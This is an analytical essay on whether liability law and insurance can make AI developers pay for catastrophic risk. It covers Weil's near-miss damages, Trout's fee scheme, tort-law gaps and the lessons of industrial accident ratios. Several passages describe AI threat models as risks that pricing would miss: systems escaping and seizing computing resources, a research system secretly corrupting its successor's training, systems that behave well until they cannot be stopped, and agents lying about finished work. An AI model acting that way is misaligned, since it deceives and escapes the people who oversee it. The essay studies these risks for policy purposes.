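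The formula divides each elasticity by the average, so only their relative sizes matter. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.001, the ratio would still be 1, and the victims would still collect the full $2 billion. A developer whose only accidents were copyright infringements would then owe the whole of N for copying text. Weil can't intend this, since he wants punitive damages only for accidents that go together with uninsurable risk. A court would need a separate test to decide which accidents qualify.

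### Choosing between a filter and containment

An example with invented figures shows how the award could change a developer's choices. Each year, the developer's system is expected to do $100 million of ordinary harm. It also has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is $1 billion of expected uninsurable harm. For $20 million a year each, the developer can buy an output filter, which blocks bad answers, or a containment measure, which restricts the computers the system can reach. The filter halves ordinary harm and cuts uninsurable risk by 10 per cent, while the containment measure cuts ordinary harm by 10 per cent and halves uninsurable risk.

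| Millions of dollars a year | Neither | Filter | Containment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Expected ordinary harm | 100 | 50 | 90 | 45 |
| Expected uninsurable harm | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 450 |
| Developer's total cost, ordinary premium only | 100 | 70 | 110 | 85 |
| Developer's total cost, with near-miss damages | 1,100 | 970 | 610 | 535 |

If the developer pays only an ordinary premium, it buys the filter. Even if there were no filter, it wouldn't buy containment, which would cost $20 million and save it only $10 million. This is true even though the insurer in the example prices ordinary harm perfectly, which real insurers have struggled to do.

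Near-miss damages add N to the developer's bill. The developer would now buy both precautions, and if it could buy only one, it would choose containment, which saves it $360 million more than the filter. Containment has an elasticity of 5 and the filter has an elasticity of 0.2, so the damages move the developer towards the precaution that reduces the risk of catastrophe more.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil argues that the precautions against insurable and uninsurable losses are largely the same. If so, developers would rarely face the choice in the table, but near-miss damages would still affect how much they spend on precautions. Suppose a single measure halved both kinds of harm and cost $60 million. It would prevent $550 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million in ordinary premiums, so without near-miss damages the developer would refuse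 it.

### When a warning shot may never come

The table assumes that the developer's expected punitive damages equal N. That is true only if every accident brings the developer to court, or if the award is large enough to make up for the accidents that don't.

Weil's explanation of CT is ambiguous on this point. He defines CT as the total "expected" compensable harm, but later says that estimating it only requires working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. Suppose the system in the drug trial had only a one-in-ten chance of injuring anyone before it was retired or caused a catastrophe.

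If CT is the harm actually done, CT is $10 million and the victims receive $2 billion in total. But the developer pays only one time in ten, so its expected payment is $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created.

If CT is the harm expected beforehand, it is a tenth of $10 million, or $1 million. Each victim's $100,000 is then a tenth of CT rather than a hundredth, so each receives $200 million, and together they receive $20 billion. A one-in-ten chance of paying $20 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is the right amount.

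| Chance of a warning shot | Award if CT is harm done | Expected payment | Award if CT is harm expected | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| One in ten | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| One in a hundred | $2 billion | $20 million | $200 billion | $2 billion, if anyone could pay |

The second reading gives the developer the right incentive, but the award soon becomes too large to collect. Trout thinks insurers could feasibly cover about $20 billion at most. If the expected uninsurable harm is $2 billion and the chance of a warning shot is one in a hundred, a developer that could pay no more than $20 billion would expect to pay $200 million, again a tenth of the expected harm. So the proposal works fully only when the chance of a warning shot is at least the expected uninsurable harm divided by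 the most that the developer and its insurers can pay. With a $20 billion limit, that chance has to be at least 10 per cent for $2 billion of expected harm and at least 50 per cent for $10 billion.

Weil accepts much of this. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, although his paper had treated harms up to $1 trillion as insurable. He would start with a low limit on what counts as insurable and let developers prove they could get more cover. A developer that bought a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary damages for harms below that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards N.

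He also said that the plan needs a high probability of at least one warning shot for each dangerous system, but not many warning shots. In principle it needs no lawsuits, because a developer that expects to pay will take care in advance. The plan therefore depends on the developer's own forecast, and a developer that is confident no small accident will happen has little to fear from the rule, however dangerous its system is. Some developers might create that confidence by preventing small accidents while leaving the large danger in place.

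### Who would pay the award

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay up front for damages it might never owe. If a system had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a $20 billion award, the fair premium would be $2 billion. If courts awarded only compensatory damages of $10 million, the fair premium for the same system would be $1 million. Weil and Arnold (2025) made the general point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

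An insurer's discounts are also worth more when premiums are larger. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nuclear insurers have long varied their premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' safety reports. A 40 per cent discount on a $2 billion premium would be $800 million, enough to pay for a great deal of safety work, but on a $1 million premium it would be only $400,000.

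Insurance would also help with developers who don't believe the danger is real. A chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero may also expect juries to agree, and so ignore the threat of an award. An insurer has a financial reason to judge the risk accurately. Weil would require cover that increased with a system's dangerous capabilities, and a developer that could neither buy the cover nor persuade investors to put up the money instead could not deploy the system. He calls this a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation. If the possible award for harm from a system were larger than insurers and investors would cover, the requirement would work much like a ban.

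American states also disagree about whether an insurer may pay punitive damages. California and New York generally forbid it, on the theory that a punishment no longer deters if an insurer pays for it. Many other states allow it, some only when a company is liable for an employee's misconduct. Where the ban applies, the insurer in the drug trial would pay only the $10 million and charge about $1 million, and the developer would owe the punitive damages itself. That could still work for Alphabet, which could pay them, but a start-up with $50 million would again be judgment-proof.

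The ban on insuring punitive damages fits Weil's damages badly, because they would also fall on developers that had done nothing malicious. Their purpose is to charge for a risk, and an insurer that prices the risk does that in advance. A legislature that created them could also require insurers to cover them. The insurance industry is more likely to push for limits or bans on punitive damages, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats as a way to make AI liability easier to insure. They would make it easier to insure, but by leaving out the danger that Weil most wants to charge for.

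### Malice and due process

Under current American law, courts award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. The developer in the drug trial may have done neither. Weil argues that this rule doesn't fit the best reason for punitive damages, which is that compensatory damages sometimes deter too little. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky and the legal scholar Steven Shavell made a similar argument years earlier. If only one victim in four sues, a company that fully compensates those who sue pays for only a quarter of the harm, so the court should multiply the award by four. Weil told AXRP that courts never took this advice and will probably not take his. His proposal also goes further than theirs, because it would make companies pay for harm that could have happened but didn't.

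The law already punishes people for some harms that didn't happen. Weil's example is attempted murder, which carries a longer sentence than a beating that causes the same injury. But a prosecutor has to prove that the attacker meant to kill, which is similar to the malice requirement that Weil wants to drop.

The Constitution is a further obstacle, because Weil's award is 200 times the victims' losses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy due process. At nine times the victims' losses, the developer would owe $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the risk it took. The multiple would be 2,000 on the reading of CT that gives the developer the right incentive.

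Weil notes that some precedents support punitive damages at high multiples of the actual loss. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) may be the most useful to him. The Court let stand $10 million of punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But that victim was a party to the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt would be outside a lawsuit over a near miss.

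Weil's answer is to legislate. A statute would tell developers in advance what they could owe, which might meet the Court's concern about fair notice. It could also cover AI alone, whereas Weil sees no way for courts to change punitive damages for AI without changing them for every industry. His paper suggests paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund. If the fund received most of the money, the charge would look more like a civil penalty than like compensation for strangers, and people would have less reason to seek out a minor AI injury to try to win $20 million. That might satisfy the Court, but this will be uncertain until it hears a case.

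### What a jury would have to estimate

N is the hardest number in the formula to find. Weil proposes that experts list the ways in which the system could have caused a catastrophe, and test the system for each. One set of tests would estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so, and another the chance that it would have done so if it could. With invented figures:

- Escape and seizure of computing resources: 20% capable × 0.5% inclined × $1 trillion = $1 billion.
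- Help with a biological weapon: 10% capable × 2% inclined × $500 billion = $1 billion.

The $2 billion sum would be a lower bound, because the experts may have overlooked other routes. It also depends heavily on the two small percentages. N would fall to $200 million if the defendant's expert put both inclinations a tenth as high, and rise to $20 billion if the plaintiff's expert put both ten times as high, and experts on AI disagree by at least that much.

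Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing rival experts, and that any policy towards AI risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is. A regulator has to make that estimate before any accident, and also has to know which precautions work. Juries' estimates can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are unbiased, because developers respond to the award they expect on average.

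This last point holds only if developers can pay the full amount that juries set. Suppose N is really $20 billion, and juries are equally likely to put it at $2 billion or $38 billion. Their average estimate is correct, but a developer that can pay at most $20 billion would pay either $2 billion or $20 billion, an average of $11 billion. Random errors by juries would therefore cut the charge for the largest risks almost in half.

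Weil's accounts also differ on how the accident should affect the estimate. In one, seeing how the system failed helps the jury. In the other, experts may use the accident to choose which dangers to examine, but must not raise their probabilities because of it, since the developer didn't know about it when it deployed the system. Treating the accident as evidence of what good testing would have found can reconcile the two. Weil's standard supports this, because it counts information that the developer "reasonably should have had". Without that clause, a developer could reduce the damages it owes by not testing. Even with it, a developer that tests for deception and finds some has created the plaintiff's best evidence, much as companies did when they wrote down what had gone wrong in a cyberattack.

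The economist Robin Hanson has suggested an approach that leaves juries less to decide. A court would check an accident against a list of ways it could resemble the start of an AI takeover, and the damages would grow exponentially with the number of matches. Weil finds this arbitrary, partly because many of the items, such as whether a system was improving itself, aren't yes-or-no questions. But he would accept a fixed formula in a statute if someone found a good one whose terms juries could estimate.

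Extinction is a special problem because the sums are so large. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. Multiplied by eight billion people, that is $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is worth $80 billion. Weil uses one in a million as an example of a risk that a developer might take, and it already costs four times what insurers could cover. The charge fits under their $20 billion ceiling only if the risk is below about one in four million. Above that, a developer would owe more than it could insure whether its risk was one in a million or one in a thousand, so the damages would give it little reason to move from the second to the first. (Existing law could produce the opposite absurdity. In nearly every state the loss of a person's own life doesn't count towards damages, so the bill for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that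 any court would be so literal.)

A proposal in Lawfare would raise the ceiling by making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could pay. It copies the state associations through which American insurers protect customers of insurers that fail. Joint liability would also give developers a reason to watch one another. But Weil, writing about joint liability in general, put the gain at less than tenfold, while the charge for a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would be 4,000 times the insurers' ceiling.

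An economic model supports part of Weil's argument. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study partly autonomous products such as self-driving cars, which cause ordinary accidents and may also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. In the model, making producers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even when it reduces research. But liability can't produce the best outcome if producers do research aimed specifically at the extreme risk. In a later version, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting that risk can perform better.

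The likely reason is that such research doesn't prevent ordinary accidents, so a surcharge on those accidents doesn't reward it. Weil's formula handles this better, because N falls when a developer makes a catastrophe less likely. But the developer gains only if the jury notices the lower risk. If juries in practice awarded some multiple of the actual harm, developers would face roughly the rule in the model, with the same weakness.

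### Trout's objections and a fee instead of an award

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* raises some of the same problems and adds two, one of which is that harms correlated with uninsurable risk may be hard to find. Apart from the drug trial, Weil's best candidates are failed takeovers, such as a system that scams people to build up resources before someone shuts it down. Weil accepts that some kinds of catastrophe may not be preceded by such near misses and would need other policies. He hopes that if one dangerous system causes no near miss, a slightly different one would, so a developer who can't tell which kind it has built would still take care. That is plausible for clumsy or short-sighted systems, but less so for a system capable enough to wait until it could succeed, which is also the most dangerous kind.

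Trout also adds that rare awards of unpredictable size give developers a poor idea of what to fix, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good engineers. This is believable, because when $2 billion is at stake, lawyers who reduce the chance of losing by ten percentage points are worth $200 million. Some of that money might still go towards safety, because a developer's best argument for a low N is a record of careful testing.

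Trout instead proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a fee for each training run above a certain size. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely they are. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expected 10 per cent of their colleagues to choose "one in 1,000" and 30 per cent did, those who chose it would earn a reward. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out each developer's own answer when setting its fee.

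For the system in the drug trial, the fee would be $2 billion, due in advance whether or not a warning shot occurred, and nobody would need to find $20 billion after an accident. This is an advantage where near misses are unlikely. But each calculation leaves out the best-informed respondent, the developer itself, and the remaining outsiders may know little about what it does to make its systems safe. Even if the truth serum gets experts to say what they believe, those beliefs may still be wrong.

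Weil told AXRP that he generally likes taxes of this sort and used to campaign for one on carbon. He thinks AI is different because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He wants to tax danger rather than size, and expects to know more about the danger after an accident. Both schemes require an estimate of N. Trout would have experts estimate it for every large training run, while Weil would have juries estimate it for the few systems that had failed in public. The juries would have better evidence, but there would be a smaller chance of collecting the money.

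Neither is close to becoming law. Weil said in 2024 that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many of the state legislators he spoke to were wary of the technology lobby. He hoped that making developers pay for their risks would look moderate once politicians were considering bans. The bills he discussed in July 2026 rely on outside verifiers, and he describes none that would let a court charge for a near miss. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil asked for an amendment that would tie these audits to compulsory insurance. The amendment wouldn't by itself change what courts award. Weil expects the risk of extreme catastrophe to have little effect on premiums, so he also wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

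## The case that catastrophes have causes insurers never price

Near-miss damages would charge a developer for catastrophic risk only if a smaller accident came first. Ordinary insurance has a similar limit, because a danger that leads to no claims before the catastrophe adds very little to the premium. Pessimists think the worst dangers from AI are mostly of this kind. If they are right, a developer could prevent all the failures that lead to ordinary claims and barely reduce its chance of causing a disaster.

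### Where the law stops

Insurers base premiums on what their customers could legally owe, so premiums leave out harms that the law doesn't make those customers pay for. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that these gaps in the law are wide, and that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, should support regulation but can't replace it.

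They accept that courts can address some AI harms. In one of their examples, a company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test and damages millions of machines. The company could well owe damages under existing law. But if a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Judges also sometimes refuse to impose "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability on a single company. Cases can last for years or even decades, and most end in settlements, so courts rarely get the chance to clarify the law.

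How much liability deters a developer also depends on the developer's own estimate of its risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect something like the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Developers that wrongly believe their models are safe will fear lawsuits least and release the most. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, because an insurer would then judge the risk. But the winner's curse can affect insurers too. If ten of them quote for the same developer, the lowest quote will often come from the one that most underestimated the risk. A single mutual insurer for the whole industry would avoid this.

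Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors, has since offered a partial answer to the problem of losses that no company could pay. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that negligence law gives even a company facing bankruptcy a reason to be careful, because a careful company might win its case and survive. His example is a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three safety regimes for a model that could do $200 billion of damage.

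| Regime | Cost | Chance of the disaster | Expected damage | Most the developer can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive regime is easily the best for society. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive regime, but his numbers support this only for the advanced one. The comprehensive regime costs $190 million more than the basic one, and adopting it would save the developer at most $50 million, even if the developer then won every lawsuit. Even with $20 billion of perfectly priced insurance cover, moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one would cost an extra $150 million and cut the premium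 by only $80 million, from $100 million to $20 million.

### Races between developers

A careless developer can make its rivals careless, because they fear falling behind. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn enough from it to get closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. Meta can't plausibly be liable for those injuries, so its insurer has no reason to charge for the effect of its release on rivals. Weil suggests regulating open models directly and creating antitrust exemptions that would let developers coordinate.

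The best reply is that lawsuits over ordinary harms may already punish developers for rushing. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a model one day before Google's. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If juries award large sums over such allegations, insurers will want to know how long a developer spends on testing.

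That would put pressure on a company that rushes but not on the rival that pushed it to rush, unless one insurer covered both, as Trout's mutual would. The mutual's financial stake in the race would be capped at its policy limits, and it would not cover foreign rivals.

Ramakrishnan also worries that liability could speed up the race. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets expects to lose a $15 billion lawsuit. Its owners will get nothing unless it earns more than $5 billion before the judgment, so they may favour a reckless release with a one-in-ten chance of earning $10 billion. If the release causes another disaster, they are no worse off. Insurance is a good remedy if the cover is large enough, because a developer whose insurer pays the judgment still has a business to protect.

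### Danger before there are customers

The rules for defective products are often stricter than ordinary negligence law, but they cover only things that a company sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan points out that this excludes a model that the developer uses internally, lends to a trusted tester or fails to protect from thieves. Negligence law does apply in these cases, so training and testing can still lead to claims. For example, if a model escaped and damaged other companies' computers, those companies could sue the developer.

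Insurers may still not pay for such an escape. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July 2026, CSIS reports, security chiefs were advised to check how their cyber and technology policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. Even if the policy does cover it, a premium based on sales does not reflect the risk of an escape.

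The harder case is a danger that injures nobody outside the company for a long time. Some researchers fear that AI systems used to automate AI research could secretly take over the process. For example, a system that writes much of a developer's code might leave a flaw in the next model's training that gives that model the same aims. At that point, no outsider has suffered a loss to sue over. Later models could inherit the flaw, and the first claim might come only after it was too late to fix the problem.

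Weil has suggested requiring developers to carry insurance at the training stage, with coverage scaled to the capabilities they expect. An insurer with billions at stake could then insist that people check the code that AI systems write. This would help with escapes, which soon cause outsiders losses that are often small enough to insure. It would help with a corrupted successor only if the insurer's inspectors could find a flaw that the developer's engineers had missed.

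### Systems that behave until they can't be stopped

A capable system with harmful aims might behave well until nobody could shut it down, which would mislead an insurer as well as a court. Suppose an insurer covers 100 AI systems that look alike. Ninety are ordinary, and each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a claim in any year. The other ten cause no trouble until nobody can stop them. After five years, about 70 of the ordinary systems have clean records, and so do all ten of the dangerous ones. The dangerous systems now make up 12.5 per cent of those with clean records, compared with 10 per cent of the original group, so a no-claims discount would go to a slightly more dangerous group. If the ten also made innocent mistakes at the ordinary rate, a clean record would not help the insurer identify them.

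Weil concedes that liability works badly when warning shots are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be. But the worry applies even if warning shots are common, as long as they are rare for the systems that could do the most damage.

Insurers could test systems for hidden misbehaviour instead of waiting for claims, but this would work only if experiments can produce a test that a deceptive system fails. Weil argues more broadly that regulators can require only known safety methods, whereas a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to invent new ones. This is an advantage of liability, since nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. But a developer that expects no warning shot does not expect to pay, so liability gives it the least incentive to invent new methods in the cases that most need them.

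### What the largest claims are about

Weil also concedes that the cheapest ways to reduce ordinary harm may do little about uninsurable risk, though he again sees no strong reason to expect this. It could be true even if no AI system ever hid anything. Losses so far give the pessimists some support. The largest losses and claims that CSIS lists are Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost after fraudsters imitated its executives with AI. The fraud is the most relevant of these to dangerous misuse, but the copyright settlement was 60 times as large. Arup also bore the fraud loss itself, rather than an AI developer.

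An insurer that followed these figures would tell developers to buy licences for the books they train on, which would be sensible advice but would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Optimists answer that these claims come from a period when most AI systems only produced text and images. They expect that as agents get access to bank accounts and company networks, more claims will come from agents' actions, and the cheapest remedies will include tighter control over them. I think that is a reasonable expectation for businesses that use agents, but little of it applies to how a developer trains its next model.

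### Misuse, theft and imitation

When a criminal uses a company's product to hurt someone, courts often excuse the company unless it could have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would call the misuse of AI foreseeable, partly because developers themselves warn about it. But some courts have protected gun makers from lawsuits over foreseeable shootings, so American states may disagree about AI as well. An insurer has no reason to charge a developer for the risk of misuse if the law wouldn't hold the developer liable for it.

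Insurers also try to avoid paying for attacks by governments. The drug company Merck went to court over about $1.4 billion of cover for the NotPetya cyberattack, which its insurers called an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and they settled in January 2024 before the state's highest court heard the case. Insurers can respond to such a defeat by writing a clearer exclusion.

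Insurers could price theft more easily. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida ruling that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against thieves who might kill people with it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that failed to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An insurer would then have a reason to reward better security, which could stop criminals and dishonest employees. Weil doubts that developers can keep out a powerful state's hackers, and thinks the government may have to set security rules and help defend the models.

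Liability can reward a developer for making the more dangerous choice of releasing an open model, which anyone can download and run. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can log what people do with it, so victims have some chance of proving that an attacker used it. Nobody keeps such logs for a downloaded copy. The following figures are invented and assume a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage.

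| | Model on the developer's computers | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the attack | 1% | 2% |
| Expected damage | $10 million | $20 million |
| Chance that victims can prove which model the attacker used | 80% | 10% |
| Fair premium | $8 million | $2 million |

Publishing the model doubles the expected damage and cuts the premium by three-quarters. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law pushes the premium up, since a jury could find the decision to publish careless in itself. Courts have also relaxed the rules of proof when a whole group of victims would otherwise get nothing. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy often couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so California's highest court let them collect from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. A similar rule could make the developers of open models pay for attacks that victims couldn't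 trace to a particular developer.

No such rule helps if the developer has no assets where the victims live. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos within a year and a half. If he is right, insuring Anthropic can delay the danger from those abilities but can't remove it. In a separate essay, *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) adds that strict liability in one country may drive developers to another. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but isn't sure the United States and China would sign one. Governments are even harder to deter through liability, because the law often shields them from lawsuits and officials care more about politics than about damages.

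### Losses without an accident

People could also lose control of their future without any accident. In this scenario, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment, companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and decide better, until people can no longer change course. Each step may benefit everyone directly involved, leaving no injured person to sue.

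Weil accepts that liability can't realistically deal with harms to the structure of society, such as AI-driven misinformation and interference in elections. A gradual loss of influence would probably be even harder for a court to measure.

Accurate premiums could even encourage institutions to replace people with AI. Suppose that mistakes by a bank's loan officers cost its insurer $50,000 a year, and that an AI system's mistakes would cost only $20,000. An insurer that priced the risk perfectly would charge the bank $30,000 less a year if it replaced the officers. This may well be an improvement for one bank, but it becomes dangerous when most institutions do the same, and no insurer covers that danger.

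Insurers that require human approval for important decisions would slow the process down. But they will require it only while people catch mistakes that the AI system misses. Once human approval stops reducing claims, customers will ask their insurers to drop the requirement because of the expense.

### How insurance could make things worse

The pessimists' argument so far is that insurance does nothing about the worst dangers. Some critics go further and argue that it could increase them, partly by removing the warning signs.

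A reader asked Weil whether liability would discourage only small incidents, when an ideal policy would leave room for small early failures that warn of larger ones. Weil agreed that companies could have strong incentives to eliminate these warning shots without doing much about catastrophic risk. For example, if an AI agent sometimes lies about having finished its work, the developer could find and fix the cause, or it could train the agent until customers stop noticing. Either would reduce claims, but the second might make the agent better at lying.

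Weil relies on the elasticity term in his formula to prevent this, but the term helps only if courts adopt the formula. Ordinary premiums have no such term, so an insurer would give the same discount for either remedy unless it inspected the training. The worry is weaker for measures that limit what an agent can reach, because these prevent some harm whatever goals the agent has.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems, since what they find may help the people suing them. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious in AI, because the public depends on developers to find dangers that few others have the expertise or access to study. He suggests extra damages for developers that injure someone after failing to investigate or to hire independent investigators, but doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation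 might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law. By 2026 he had concluded that AI needs regulation before any harm occurs, because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging.

A different remedy is to protect people who report problems, as the proposed AI incident database could do. It would copy the aviation reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. According to CSIS, that system removes names from reports and gives the people who file them some protection from punishment. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year. An AI version could reveal many failures that companies would otherwise hide, including clumsy attempts at deception by AI systems, but not the plans of a system that has never done anything worth reporting.

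#### Certificates that reassure too much

Customers may take an insurer's certificate of reliability as proof that a system is safe in general, although the certifier never tested it for dangerous capabilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the secrecy of AI development makes it difficult or impossible for outsiders to judge whether developers' safety claims are true. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent testing organisations, which still depend on those developers for access to their models.

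Certification matters more when it brings legal protection. CSIS praises an Ohio bill under which courts would presume that a certified developer is not liable for the kinds of harm its certificate covers. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled its certifier or hidden a serious risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection reduces the incentive to exceed the standard and could freeze safety practices while people still know little about the dangers.

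As a safeguard, the Ohio bill bars certifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. A certifier that is also the insurer has its own money at stake, but only for the harms it might have to pay for.

#### Faster adoption

Insurance could also increase risk by helping AI to spread faster. CSIS counts faster adoption as one of the main benefits of insurance, along with fewer harms and cheaper precautions. In a Geneva Association survey, more than 90 per cent of corporate insurance buyers wanted cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance, which they hope will speed up the use of new technology.

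Someone who thinks the main danger is that AI is advancing too fast will see faster adoption as a drawback. More business customers mean more revenue, which pays for training more capable models, so safer chatbots could help finance a more dangerous successor. The effect may be modest, because businesses have adopted generative AI very quickly under old policies that didn't mention it. Insurance priced for AI risks would speed up adoption compared with a world in which insurers excluded AI, but perhaps not compared with the past few years.

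The optimists can also reply that wider use reveals faults earlier, while systems are still weak enough to fix. This is true of faults that show up in ordinary use, but not of systems that behave well until they have a chance to cause serious harm.

The most important questions are who has to buy the insurance and who pays for the largest losses. Voluntary cover makes it easier for businesses to adopt AI, while compulsory cover on Weil's terms would keep a system off the market if neither insurers nor investors would back it. A government backstop could undo that restraint. CSIS recommends one for catastrophic losses, modelled on the American nuclear scheme, with private insurers and the industry paying first. Weil thinks the nuclear scheme is a bad model for AI because it limits what companies owe and leaves the public to bear the rest. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor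 safe, so regulators can require it. Nobody can yet write such rules for the most capable AI systems, so he wants their developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

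## Whether small accidents and disasters share causes in other industries

AI has no history of catastrophes to compare with its ordinary failures, but mines, refineries, railways and airlines have had both small accidents and disasters. Safety specialists have argued since 1931 about whether the two have the same causes.

### Heinrich's two claims

The argument began with Herbert Heinrich, who had spent most of his career in insurance. He studied injury claims and estimated that out of every 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 hurt nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a disabling injury. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, analyzed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury he found 10 minor ones, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents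 with no visible damage. Many companies concluded that they could prevent deaths by preventing cuts and sprains.

*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) argues that researchers have confused two claims: that the ratio of minor injuries to deaths is fixed, so halving minor injuries would halve deaths, and that small and serious accidents have the same causes. Suppose impatient motorists keep racing trains to a level crossing. Most get across, some damage their cars and a few die, all for the same reason. If the trains ran faster, more of the collisions would kill, so the ratio would change although the cause had not. The ratio can also stay fixed when the causes differ. A factory might have 29 strained backs for every electrocution, year after year, but teaching workers to lift safely would not prevent any electrocutions.

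The ratio of minor to serious accidents varies. Bird's figures differ from Heinrich's, and a German researcher, Skiba, estimated 70,000 near accidents for every death. Wright also cites Groeneweg's analysis of oil industry statistics, in which the correlation between deaths and injuries that kept people off work was 0.66, so these injuries account for about 43 per cent of the variation in deaths. For milder injuries, after which people moved to lighter work, the correlation was 0.47, which accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation.

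Heinrich's evidence for shared causes was thin. He sorted 50,000 accidents by cause, apparently by himself, and gave each accident only one cause. He left the comparison out of later editions of his book. Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, who revised the 1980 edition after his death, rejected the idea that minor and severe accidents share causes. They pointed out that handling materials accounted for 25 per cent of temporary disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13 per cent of the deaths and permanent total disabilities and almost none of the lesser injuries.

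Wright replies that nobody can infer causes from such figures. The same rushed supervisor might cause both a strained back and an electrocution. That is fair, but an employer who set priorities by the number of injuries would still spend money on making lifting safer and neglect the wiring.

Something like this may have happened across the American economy. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, recordable injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2009 to 2.8 in 2019, while the death rate for all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. Some employers may have reported a smaller share of their injuries, and many of the deaths were road accidents, which factory safety programmes don't address. Even so, the falling injury rate did not mean that work was becoming less deadly.

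### The refinery with the best injury rate

In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told the company's head of refining that the site's recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Eight months later an explosion there killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Relief valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. Before the restart, managers knew that the tower's level transmitter, sight glass and pressure valve were faulty, but nobody repaired them.

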